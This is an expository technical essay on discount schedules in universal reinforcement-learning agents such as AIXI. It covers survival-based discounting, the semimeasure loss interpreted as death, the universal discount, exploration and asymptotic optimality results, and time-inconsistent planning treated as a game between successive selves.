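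In some cases, the weighting clearly belongs to the environment. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, note that the classical economic model leaves it unclear whether reasons for impatience belong in the discount function or in the stream of future rewards. Their example is a lawyer who is paid by the hour during the week and buys a quick sandwich for lunch, but might queue for a better lunch at the weekend. The lawyer's patience hasn't changed, but waiting costs income only on weekdays.

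Investment has a similar effect. If money grows by 5 percent a year with compound interest, someone with no time preference should treat 105 units next year as equivalent to 100 now, and each further year of delay divides the value by 1.05 again. This is geometric discounting. With simple interest at rate $k$, the value of a unit after a delay $d$ is $1/(1+kd)$, which is hyperbolic. An observer who saw the choices but didn't know about the interest could mistake either pattern for a preference for early reward.

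Reward-summable environments are less suitable for practical tests of intelligence. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test that an examiner could stop at any time and could give to any machine, animal or person. They argue that for a test with few environments and few interactions to be reliable, its environments must distinguish between agents, react immediately and have balanced expected scores.

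Bounding total reward at 1 doesn't ensure that an environment is useful for testing agents. One reward-summable environment gives a reward of 1 at the first step whatever the agent does, so it can't distinguish between agents. Another gives no reward until step one million, long after any examiner would have stopped. An agent that receives 0.99 in its first ten steps can gain at most 0.01 from anything it learns later. These objections are stronger against a test than against a definition, and Legg and Hutter present their measure only as a definition.

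### A discount factor as a chance of survival

The weighting could also come from what the agent expects to happen to it. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can justify geometric discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The probability of surviving $n$ steps is then $\gamma^n$. If the agent counts all rewards equally but gets them only while it is alive, its expected total from the present step $k$ is

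$$r_k+\gamma r_{k+1}+\gamma^2r_{k+2}+\cdots$$

This equals the geometrically discounted sum. With $\gamma=0.95$, the agent has a 5 percent chance of dying at each step and an 86 percent chance of surviving the three steps before it takes the growing prize. It doesn't wait another step because the increase in the prize, from 0.80 to 0.83, isn't worth another 5 percent risk of losing everything.

An agent that favors early reward because it believes it is in danger makes the same choices as one that would favor it regardless, but only the first would be making a mistake if it were safe. Learning that it was safe could change the first agent's plan, so the argument that impatience must be a desire because no further fact would change it doesn't apply to that agent.

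However, the phrase "doesn't care what happens afterwards" describes a goal. Someone saving for their children's education might not discount the money at all for the risk of dying first, because it would still reach the children. The agent needs a value for what happens after its death as well as a belief about how likely death is.

### The probability missing from AIXI's predictions

AIXI's mathematics may already include a belief about death. Some of the programs it considers stop, or run forever, without producing the next percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI can't exclude them. Suppose two programs remain, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the less likely one never produces another percept. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept then add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is called the semimeasure loss, because a semimeasure is like a probability distribution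 but can sum to less than 1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept has no new history to respond to, so it takes no more actions. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI therefore acts as if death had that reward, although nobody wrote it into the model.

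Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it can, because death's hidden value stays at 0. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 puts them between −1 and 0, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards are nonnegative and it has a better option. With the same beliefs about survival, it chooses certain death whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

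*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the effect of danger with what Wyeth and Hutter call a "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent gives step $t$ the weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has the value

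$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot1=1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of still being there to collect the reward at step $t$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23$$

Without the danger, always taking action 2 would be worth 2. With it, the safer policy is better.

This sum depends only on the product of the discount weight and the survival probability, but the two are not interchangeable, because a discount schedule treats all actions alike and only action 2 is dangerous. The combined factor is 1/2 per step for the agent that always takes action 1 and 1/4 for the one that always takes action 2. No single list of weights can represent both, so a risk that depends on the agent's actions has to be part of its model of the environment.

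Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in AIXI's predictions has anything to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops making predictions might just be a poor model of a world that continues. They suggest one could also treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and calculate values by assuming the worst possible continuation.

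If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so both interpretations give the same values. In the perilous environment, though, the lowest reward is 1. If predictions stop after $t$ completed steps, which has probability $2^{-(t+1)}$ under action 2, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every later step, and those steps have a total weight of $2^{-t}$. This adds

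$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2^{-(t+1)}\cdot2^{-t}=\frac23$$

to the value of always taking action 2, which becomes 4/3. It is now better than always taking action 1. The ranking of these two policies therefore depends on what the missing probability means, and AIXI's formula doesn't settle that.

### An unknown risk and the hyperbolic curve

A constant, known risk of death leads to geometric weights. In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that a constant but unknown risk can lead to hyperbolic ones. Story and colleagues give the formula. Suppose the hazard rate, the risk of death per unit of time, is $\lambda$. The probability of surviving for a time $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. An agent that doesn't know $\lambda$ has to average this over all the values it considers possible. If its beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average is

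$$\int_0^\infty \frac1k e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac1k\cdot\frac{1}{1/k+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is the hyperbolic curve. It falls quickly at first because the agent might face a high risk, in which case it will probably die soon. It then falls more slowly because the agent is likely to survive for a long time only if the risk is low.

Hyperbolic weights caused a reversal earlier, when an agent with $\kappa=1$ planned at step 1 to wait for a reward of 1 at step 5 but then took 0.65 at step 4. That agent applied the same curve afresh at every step. An agent whose curve comes from beliefs has to take into account that it has survived so far, and this is evidence that the risk is low. After it has survived for a time $s$, Bayes' rule multiplies its original distribution by $e^{-\lambda s}$. The result is again exponential, but with mean $k/(1+ks)$. With $k=1$, its beliefs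 change as follows:

| Steps survived | Average hazard rate | Chance of surviving the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At step 1, this agent gives itself a 1/4 chance of reaching step 4 and a 1/5 chance of reaching step 5. It plans to wait at step 4, because $1/5$ is more than $0.65/4$. Once it reaches step 4, its chance of reaching step 5 is 0.80. Waiting is then worth 0.80 and stopping is worth 0.65, so it keeps to its plan.

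This holds for any survival curve. Let $S(t)$ be the agent's original probability of being alive at step $t$. If it is alive at step $k$, its probability of being alive at a later step $t$ is

$$d^k_t=\frac{S(t)}{S(k)}=\frac{S(1)}{S(k)}\,d^1_t$$

The factor $S(1)/S(k)$ doesn't depend on $t$, so each later list of weights is a positive multiple of the first. This is the condition in Theorem 13, so the agent is time-consistent wherever the theorem applies. For the hyperbolic curve, the weights have the same form as those of Drouhin's consistent person. An unknown constant risk can't explain why someone reverses their plans unless they fail to learn from having survived.

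Beliefs like these don't always solve the problem of infinite totals. The probabilities $1/(1+kt)$ shrink to zero, so the agent is certain to die eventually. But their sum is infinite, and so is the agent's expected lifetime, because it can't rule out very low risks of death. If it could earn a reward of 1 at every step while alive, its expected total would be infinite, and it would still need a discount schedule or a restriction on its environment.

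AIXI's beliefs about death weaken in a similar way. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with an otherwise identical safe one. AIXI can never observe its own death, so surviving a step can only raise the probability it assigns to the safe version or leave it unchanged. Suppose an agent starts with equal confidence in both versions, and the risky one has a 5 percent chance of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, the agent assigns the risky version a probability of 26 percent, and after 100, 0.6 percent. Its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step falls from 2.5 percent to 1.3 percent and then to 0.03 percent, even if the true risk is 5 percent throughout.

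Martin and colleagues prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually takes approaches zero, so that risk can't provide a permanent discount factor of 0.95. AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI may never jump and so never collect evidence that jumping is safe. Their formula for the value of a policy also includes a separate discount schedule, so in their model the chance of death adds to the schedule and doesn't replace it.

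### What evidence should change

Evidence about danger can distinguish the survival account from the goal view, because it should change a belief about survival but not a pure preference for early reward.

Suppose two agents both wait three steps for the growing prize. One has a discount factor of 0.95 as a matter of preference and is sure it will survive. The other has no preference about timing but believes that it has a 5 percent chance of dying at each step. An experimenter now gives both of them convincing evidence about the true risk:

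| Risk of death per step | Agent with the belief waits | Agent with the preference waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| 1 percent | 8 or 9 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.1 percent | 30 steps | 3 steps |

The agent with the preference also accounts for real danger, so it waits only two steps when the risk is 5 percent, but it never waits more than three, however small the risk becomes. The agent with the belief waits longer and longer as the risk falls. If it became certain of its survival, it would no longer weight rewards by time, and the growing prize would again have no best stopping time.

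An agent can also have both a time preference and a belief about its survival. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a survival probability of 0.98 per step, the product is about 0.95, so the agent waits three steps. An observer can't tell from its choices how much of the 0.95 is preference. If evidence then convinces the agent that it is safe, it waits four steps. Further reassurance has no effect because the remaining discounting comes from its preference.

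A similar comparison works when the time weighting comes from the environment. An agent that waits three steps only because the prizes shrink will wait longer once they stop shrinking, but an agent's preferences stay the same when its environment changes.

There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect people's patience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's account into two assumptions: that people's estimated probability of receiving a delayed reward falls hyperbolically with the delay, and that they value the reward at its expected value, with no further discount for disliking the wait itself. Story and colleagues report that the estimates do fall hyperbolically, and that people whose estimates fall faster also discount delayed rewards more steeply. This correlation suggests that beliefs explain part of people's impatience,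 but it can't show that they explain all of it. A stronger test would be to change people's estimates and measure whether their patience changes by as much as the account predicts.

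## Whether there is a best horizon for a more intelligent agent to find

If one schedule were correct in theory, an agent with any other schedule would be making a mistake, and choosing the schedule would be a matter of intelligence. Hutter looked for such a schedule in his 2003 exposition of AIXI. He set aside horizons tailored to one problem, such as the length of a chess game, and asked which horizon would suit an agent that might face any problem.

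### Schedules that leave a number to choose

If the agent will run for exactly $m$ steps, counting every reward up to step $m$ gives the largest total. But designers rarely know $m$ in advance. Hutter points out that how long people run an agent often depends on how good its output is. If an agent's plans produce good output only at step 10,000, its owners may switch it off at step 500.

Geometric weights favour early results, but someone still has to choose their time scale. With power weights, the horizon is a multiple of the agent's age. Hutter found this appealing, since people aged $k$ years seldom plan for much more than the next $k$ years. The multiple still has to be chosen, and Hutter asked only that it be of ordinary size, because an extreme one would need its own justification. He thought power weights might be good enough for every practical purpose, but he was uncomfortable with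 limiting an agent's foresight from the start.

### The universal discount

Hutter therefore preferred the universal discount, $2^{-K(k)}$, which gives more weight to steps whose numbers have short programs. It can substitute for steeper discount schedules and has no numerical parameter to set.

The weights are uneven. A million has a short program because it is a power of ten, while most numbers of that size have no description much shorter than their digits. If the shortest programs for 1,000,000 and 837,461 are 12 and 25 bits long, the agent cares 8,192 times as much about the first step as about the second. Overall, the weights shrink about as slowly as weights with a finite sum can. For most steps the weight is at most $1/k$, and it is never below a constant times $1/(k\log^2 k)$.

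To see why the effective horizon outgrows every computable function, take any computable rule $f$ that assigns larger numbers to later steps, such as $f(k)=2^k$. Adding instructions for applying $f$ turns a program for $k$ into a program for $f(k)$. These instructions have some fixed length of $c$ bits, so step $f(k)$ has at least $2^{-c}$ times the weight of step $k$. The same is true of every step after $k$, and adding them all up gives

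$$\Gamma_{f(k)}\ge 2^{-c}\,\Gamma_k$$

If $c=20$, then at every age $k$ at least about a millionth of the remaining weight lies at step $2^k$ or later. At step 100, that means beyond step $10^{30}$. With weights of $1/t^2$, the share beyond step $2^k$ would shrink towards zero as the agent aged. For any rule $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, a small enough $\varepsilon$ puts the effective horizon past $f(k)$ at every age $k$.

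The universal discount still involves an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. If the computer has a short built-in command for 837,461, reward at that step counts more than reward at almost any other. Program lengths on two universal computers differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so the horizon outgrows every computable function on both. But the agent's decisions can differ. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1 at step A and the same reward at step B. If the programs for A and B are 12 and 14 bits long on one computer, but 14 and 12 bits long on another, A counts four times as much as B on the first and a quarter as much on the second.

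AIXI's prior also depends on the computer, and the consequences of that can be much worse. For an agent that only predicts, changing the computer changes the limit on the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no comparable protection. For any computable policy, some universal computer produces a prior that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. If AIXI's lifetime is fixed, every policy is its only optimal policy under some prior.

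The universal discount avoids an arbitrary number, but it depends on the choice of universal computer, or programming language, and no one has found a principled way to make that choice. Leike describes an attempt to define natural universal computers by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because its averaging procedure has no stable result.

In 2003, Hutter left open whether any large and simple horizon would do, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, or whether the choice would turn out to be a central problem for planning in general. By 2006, he was recommending that the reward at step $k$ be weighted by $1/k^2$, largely because this needs no fixed time scale.

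### Why an immortal agent never stops working

One could try to avoid choosing by letting the horizon go to infinity. Hutter's objection is that "immortal agents are lazy", and he illustrates it with the holiday example, in which $\sqrt{l}$ days of work in a row earn $l$ days off. With a lifetime of $m$ days, the best plan is to work for $s$ days and rest for the remaining $s^2$, so that

$$s+s^2=m$$

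For $m=110$, this gives 100 days of rest. Splitting up the work gives less rest. An agent that alternates between two days of work and four of rest gets only 72 days.

The best plan looks better as the lifetime grows, with the agent resting for 91 percent of a 110-day lifetime and 99 percent of a 10,100-day one. But if the agent has worked every day so far, the best plan for any sufficiently long lifetime has it work today too, so in the limit it never rests. Hutter expects AIXI to do the same once it has discovered the rules, however one defines the infinite limit.

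Maximizing average reward per day avoids this problem. An agent could work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. It would have rested on 87.5 percent of days after 10 rounds and 98.5 percent after 100. Its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible, without anyone having chosen a horizon.

But a finite delay doesn't change an infinite average, because a fixed loss divided by more and more days shrinks toward zero. An agent that worked for a million days before starting this routine would score the same. Comparing the two agents' running totals would reveal the loss, but Hutter notes that in general environments the difference between such totals may never converge.

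### When average and discounted reward agree

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, the 2006 paper, Hutter compares two ways to score an infinite sequence of rewards. One is the average reward from step 1 to step $m$, as $m$ grows. The other is the discounted value of all rewards from step $k$ on, divided by $\Gamma_k$, as $k$ grows. He proves that if both scores settle down to a limit, the limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of bounded rewards and every schedule whose weights have a finite sum and never increase. (The universal discount doesn't qualify, because its weights jump up and down.)

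Either score can fail to settle down, as three sequences of ones and zeros show:

| Rewards | Average | Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, ... equal rewards | 1/2 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... equal rewards | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

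A geometric agent's horizon has a constant length, so once the runs are long enough it covers little besides the current run. In the first two sequences, a horizon that grows in proportion to age or faster covers more and more runs. Hutter proves that with such a horizon, if the average converges, the discounted value does too. If the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. Under power weights the horizon grows in proportion to age, so both results apply, and each score converges if the other does.

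The schedule can matter in the long run despite this result, because the theorem applies to a sequence of rewards that is already given, and agents with different schedules may choose different sequences. In the earlier comparison, the steady agent's reward settles at 0.9 and the explorer's at 1.0, whatever the schedule, but an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ would still choose the steady agent's results at step 1.

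### When more patience stops making a difference

In some environments, making an agent more patient eventually stops changing which policy is best. A finite Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such environment has a threshold below 1 such that one policy is best for every discount factor between that threshold and 1. Researchers call this policy Blackwell optimal.

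This is because an agent in such an environment needs to consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the value curves of any two policies either coincide or cross a finite number of times. When $\gamma$ is above the last crossing, the ranking of the policies stays the same.

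In the earlier five-step loop, where the agent can have a reward of 1 at the start or 2 at the end, this critical factor is about 0.84, so agents with $\gamma=0.85$ and $\gamma=0.9999$ behave identically.

AIXI has to deal with every computable environment, and no single discount factor is high enough for all of them. The critical factor is about 0.993 for a loop of 100 steps and about 0.99993 for a loop of 10,000. Some environments have no critical factor. In the growing-prize environment, the agent waits three steps when $\gamma=0.95$ and 98 or 99 when $\gamma=0.9999$. The wait keeps growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so in the limit the agent never takes the prize. Blackwell's proof doesn't apply here because the prize is different for every length of wait, so there are infinitely many states.

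Hutter warns in the 2006 paper that the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 can produce very poor behaviour, and that the values may not converge outside a restricted class of Markov decision processes. For AIXI's wider class of environments, the mathematics therefore supports the remark by Genewein and colleagues that the trade-off has no unique optimal solution.

### When an agent stops exploring

The agents discussed so far have mostly known the rules of their environment. An agent that doesn't know them has to give up some reward to learn more about them, and its discount schedule affects whether it does.

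The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers to pull. Following an example from Leike, suppose that one lever always gives a reward of 0.9. Of ten other levers, one always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. The agent considers each of the ten equally likely to be the good one. If it tries them one after another, it will make an average of 4.5 pulls without reward before it finds the good lever, and then get a reward of 1 on every pull.

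With $\gamma=0.95$, trying the other levers is worth 0.80 and staying with the safe one is worth 0.90, so the agent never tries them. With $\gamma=0.99$, trying them is worth 0.96, so the agent does. But if the safe lever gave a reward of 0.97, the agent with $\gamma=0.99$ would stay with it too. Hutter notes that for every $\gamma$ below 1, there are bandit problems in which the best policy under the agent's beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior lever.

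An agent whose horizon grows doesn't stay stuck on the safe lever. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ and a reward of 0.9 from the safe lever, the best plan is to start trying the other levers at about step 80. By then, the trial takes up only a small part of the horizon.

The same reasoning covers many larger environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can always reach every state, whatever it has done before. It can explore such an environment thoroughly in a fixed number of steps, and these take up a smaller fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows. Leike reports Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent which considers only finite environments of this kind will eventually act optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit. If the horizon stays bounded, the agent may not.

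AIXI considers many more environments than these. Hutter once claimed that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every relevant environment, though he had no proof. Laurent Orseau proved in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that it can fail.

In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action leads into a corridor with no rewards. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight. AIXI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate over time, so it eventually learns that the corridor is nearly worthless and stops entering it. Another world is identical until AIXI has stopped, but from then on the second action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never discovers this, so it receives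 1/2 per step forever when it could have received 1.

More patience doesn't help, because the corridor gets longer to match. At step 100, the corridor must be 90 steps long for an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ and 9,900 steps long for an agent with weights of $1/(k(k+1))$. The proof works for every computable discount schedule.

Orseau nevertheless calls AIXI's behaviour the most rational available. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all the environments it considers, which doesn't guarantee success in each one. An agent that keeps checking the corridor does better in worlds that change and worse in worlds that don't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding more exploration to AIXI can reduce the problem.

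### Which schedules allow an agent to learn to act optimally

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, found that whether another agent could succeed where AIXI failed depends on the discount schedule. At each step, they compare the agent's value with the best value any agent could still achieve from that position, using the agent's own schedule for both. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every deterministic computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero in every such environment, so it can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

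There is a proof that no agent is strongly optimal under any computable schedule. Suppose that "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down", because each one opens a gap between the agent's value and the optimal value. But in another world that looks the same to this agent, a long enough run of "down" would lead to a reward of 1 forever, so the agent is not strongly optimal there.

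The weak standard allows occasional long runs, and under it the schedules give different results. With geometric weights, a weakly optimal agent exists. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. At step $k$, it has a probability of $1/k$ of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\log k$ steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so they can uncover any reward the agent cares about. They take up only about 95 of the first million steps on average, if the logarithm is natural.

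No weakly optimal agent exists for weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, which are almost exactly the weights Hutter recommended in 2006. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so a reward that matters to the agent at step $t$ may require unbroken exploration from step $t$ to step $2t$, which is half the agent's life by then. If the agent keeps exploring like this, its average gap never shrinks to zero, and if it stops, it may miss the reward.

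No computable agent can meet even the weak standard, whatever its schedule, because an environment can contain a copy of the agent's program and reward only actions the agent would not choose. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and that the real world doesn't usually seem so hostile.

Leike stresses that both impossibility results about schedules concern deterministic agents. An agent that acts partly at random can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its horizon is bounded.

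Leike proves that Thompson sampling meets a third standard, optimality in mean, under which the expected gap shrinks to zero. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one full effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The result holds for every computable discount schedule with a finite sum.

| Standard | Kind of schedule | Does an agent exist that meets it? |
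|---|---|---|
| Strong, deterministic agent | Any computable schedule | No |
| Strong, randomising agent | Bounded horizon, such as geometric | Yes |
| Weak | Geometric | Yes, but no computable deterministic one |
| Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than age | Yes |
| Weak, deterministic agent | Horizon grows in proportion to age, such as power | No |
| In mean | Any computable schedule with a finite sum | Yes |

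The fourth row comes from an agent that Lattimore designed later, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so.

The difficulty remains without a discount schedule. Lattimore and Hutter also consider reward-summable environments, in which the agent maximises its total reward. All of their impossibility results still hold there, but the positive result for geometric weights does not.

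These standards have a serious weakness as definitions of good learning, because they only compare an agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent falls into a trap, the best policy from inside the trap does just as badly, so the agent counts as optimal from then on (*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, 2020). Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, since any of them might contain something valuable.

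### A range of horizons instead of a best one

Leike's results come closest to recommending a schedule. They favour horizons that grow without limit but more slowly than the agent's age. One example is

$$\gamma_t=\frac{e^{-\sqrt t}}{\sqrt t}$$

Its 5 percent effective horizon is about 70 steps at step 100 and about 600 at step 10,000, compared with 1,900 and 190,000 for weights of $1/t^2$.

An agent with this schedule can do well even when judged by undiscounted reward. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the reward lost by having followed a bad policy up to now, discounted by the agent's schedule, shrinks to zero over time. In such an environment, if an agent is optimal in mean, the gap between its average undiscounted reward per step and the highest possible average also shrinks to zero. The theorem requires positive weights that never increase and a horizon that grows more slowly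 than the agent's age. In the five-step loop, an agent with $\gamma=0.8$ always takes the smaller reward and loses 0.2 per step forever, while an agent with Leike's schedule switches to the larger reward at about step 12.

This gives some support to the intelligence view, since it provides a reason to prefer certain horizons that doesn't depend on the agent's own time preference. But it doesn't narrow the choice to one schedule, because horizons that grow like $\sqrt t$, $\log t$ or $t^{0.9}$ all qualify. The theorems also concern only the limit, so they don't determine how an agent should weigh the first billion steps. And they don't cover environments such as the box with two buttons, where the first press is final and the choice of horizon matters most.

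The learning results cause difficulties for the goal view too. On that view, replacing geometric weights with $1/(k(k+1))$ changes only what the agent wants, since its prior and computing power stay the same. Yet the choice of weights also determines whether any deterministic agent can learn to act optimally in the weak sense. A defender can reply that some wants are harder to satisfy than others, and that the standard of optimality changes with the weights. A geometric agent has to find only rewards that arrive within a fixed number of steps, while an agent with power weights has to find rewards that take longer and longer to arrive. Its failure therefore doesn't make it less intelligent than the geometric agent. But someone who regards patience as a form of intelligence can't appeal to these results either, because under the weak standard the more far-sighted weights make optimal behaviour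 impossible for a deterministic agent to learn.

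## When an agent reverses its own plans: changed goals or poor reasoning

An agent with an inconsistent schedule can drop a plan without learning anything new. On the goal view, its reasoning may be faultless. It weights the future differently at step 1 and step 2, so it resembles two competent agents with different goals, the second taking over from the first. On the intelligence view, it is a single agent that plans badly.

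In the second half of their 2013 paper, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player, or "self", chooses one action and has its own list of weights. This lets them separate the effect of changing weights from the effect of failing to foresee the change.

### An agent that foresees its next self

Their example lasts three steps. The first self can stop at once for a reward of 4, or go on for a reward of 1. If it goes on, the second self can stop for a reward of 3, or go on for a reward of 1 now and 3 at the last step. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights step 2 at 3 and step 3 at 1.

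| Path | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value still to come for the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then stop | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the third path, which it values at 9. But if it goes on at step 1, the second self will stop, because the second self values stopping at 9 and going on at 6. A first self that foresees this takes the sure 8. One that ignores the change in its weights goes on and gets 5 instead of the 9 it expected.

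These two agents have the same weights at every step and the same knowledge of the environment. They disagree only about what the agent will do at step 2, and the agent that goes on is wrong. Lattimore and Hutter call it irrational for an agent to ignore such a change if it knows about it, and to that extent the intelligence view is right.

AIXI with a moving window makes this kind of mistake because its formula fills in later actions by maximising with the present weights. The programs in its prior take the agent's actions as inputs, so they predict observations and rewards but not actions. AIXI can therefore learn everything about its environment and still mispredict its own later actions.

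Correcting the forecast doesn't remove the conflict. The agent that takes 8 would still prefer 9, but it can't get 9 because its next self wants something else.

### Plans that no later self will break

Backward induction, the method that led to 8, starts with what the last self will do, then finds what the self before it will do given that, and so on back to the present. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no self, after any history, could gain by changing only its own action. An agent following this policy therefore never has a reason to depart from it.

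Backward induction starts from the last step, which an endless future lacks. Lattimore and Hutter nevertheless prove in Theorem 19 that an equilibrium exists for every discount matrix, under the same assumptions as Theorem 13. For each step $t$, they set all later rewards to zero, which gives a finite game that backward induction can solve. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to behave in the first ten steps, so infinitely many of these solutions must agree there. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the first twenty steps, and so on. This defines one policy for the whole future. If some self could gain by departing from this policy, it could also gain by departing from the solution to a long enough finite game, since very late rewards hardly matter to it. But no self can gain by departing from the solutions to the finite games.

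The proof doesn't show how to compute the policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for environments with finitely many states. In this model, each self discounts geometrically, but the discount factor changes from one self to the next and approaches a limit. Except for a few special limits, the same policy is optimal for all sufficiently late selves, so backward induction can start from that policy.

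The method can be very slow. Gan and colleagues prove that just finding the first action can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description, even if the discount factor changes only once. With a constant factor, the time grows only polynomially. A real agent might know exactly how its weights will change and still reverse its plans because it lacks the computing power to allow for the change. That explanation wouldn't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

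Foresight can also lead to an action that neither self would choose if its own discount factor applied at every step. In another of their examples, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. The agent would stay where it is if the factor were always 0.1, and would move to a second state if it were always 0.8. The first self foresees that the next self will make this move, which brings no immediate reward, so it takes a third option that gives a reward of 4 now and 3 at every later step.

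### Two equilibria in the postponement example

In the growing-prize environment, an agent with a two-step window postpones forever if it ignores its later selves. If it takes them into account, it stops, following one of exactly two equilibrium policies. One stops at every odd step and waits at every even step, and the other does the reverse.

Under the first policy, the self at step 1 takes 1/2. It would gain nothing by waiting, because the self at step 2 would also wait and step 3 lies outside its window. Under the second policy, the self at step 1 waits and the self at step 2 takes 2/3. Under either policy, no self has a reason to deviate, because each expects the others to follow the policy.

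Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the second policy, since it moves first and prefers 2/3. But the first self gains by waiting only if the self at step 2 stops, which that self will do only if it expects the self at step 3 to wait. The weights alone don't determine these expectations. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that how an agent should choose among equilibria is an open problem, and count this as another reason to use consistent schedules.

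The example also shows that two kinds of reversal differ in who benefits. In the three-step game, when the agent ignores the change, its first self gets a value of 5 instead of 8, but its second self benefits from the mistake. Their interests seem to conflict. When the agent postpones forever, no self gets anything. If it stopped at step 2, the first two selves would get a reward of 2/3 within their windows, and every later self would still get nothing. No self would lose, so different goals can't justify the postponement. They explain why the agent is tempted to wait, but it wouldn't wait forever without a false forecast.

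### Behaviour that fits no single schedule

One might hope to describe an agent that allows for its later selves as having a single compromise schedule. Theorem 22 rules this out in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which a coin toss at step 1 sends the agent to one of two versions of the three-step game, which now runs from step 2 to step 4. The versions differ in one reward:

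| Path after the coin toss | Rewards in version A | Rewards in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Go on, then stop | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| **Equilibrium choice** | **Stop at once** | **Go on twice** |

Version A is the game from before, so the agent takes the 4. In version B, going on is worth 6 to the later self and stopping only 3, so it goes on. The earlier self can now count on getting its favourite path, worth 9, so it goes on too.

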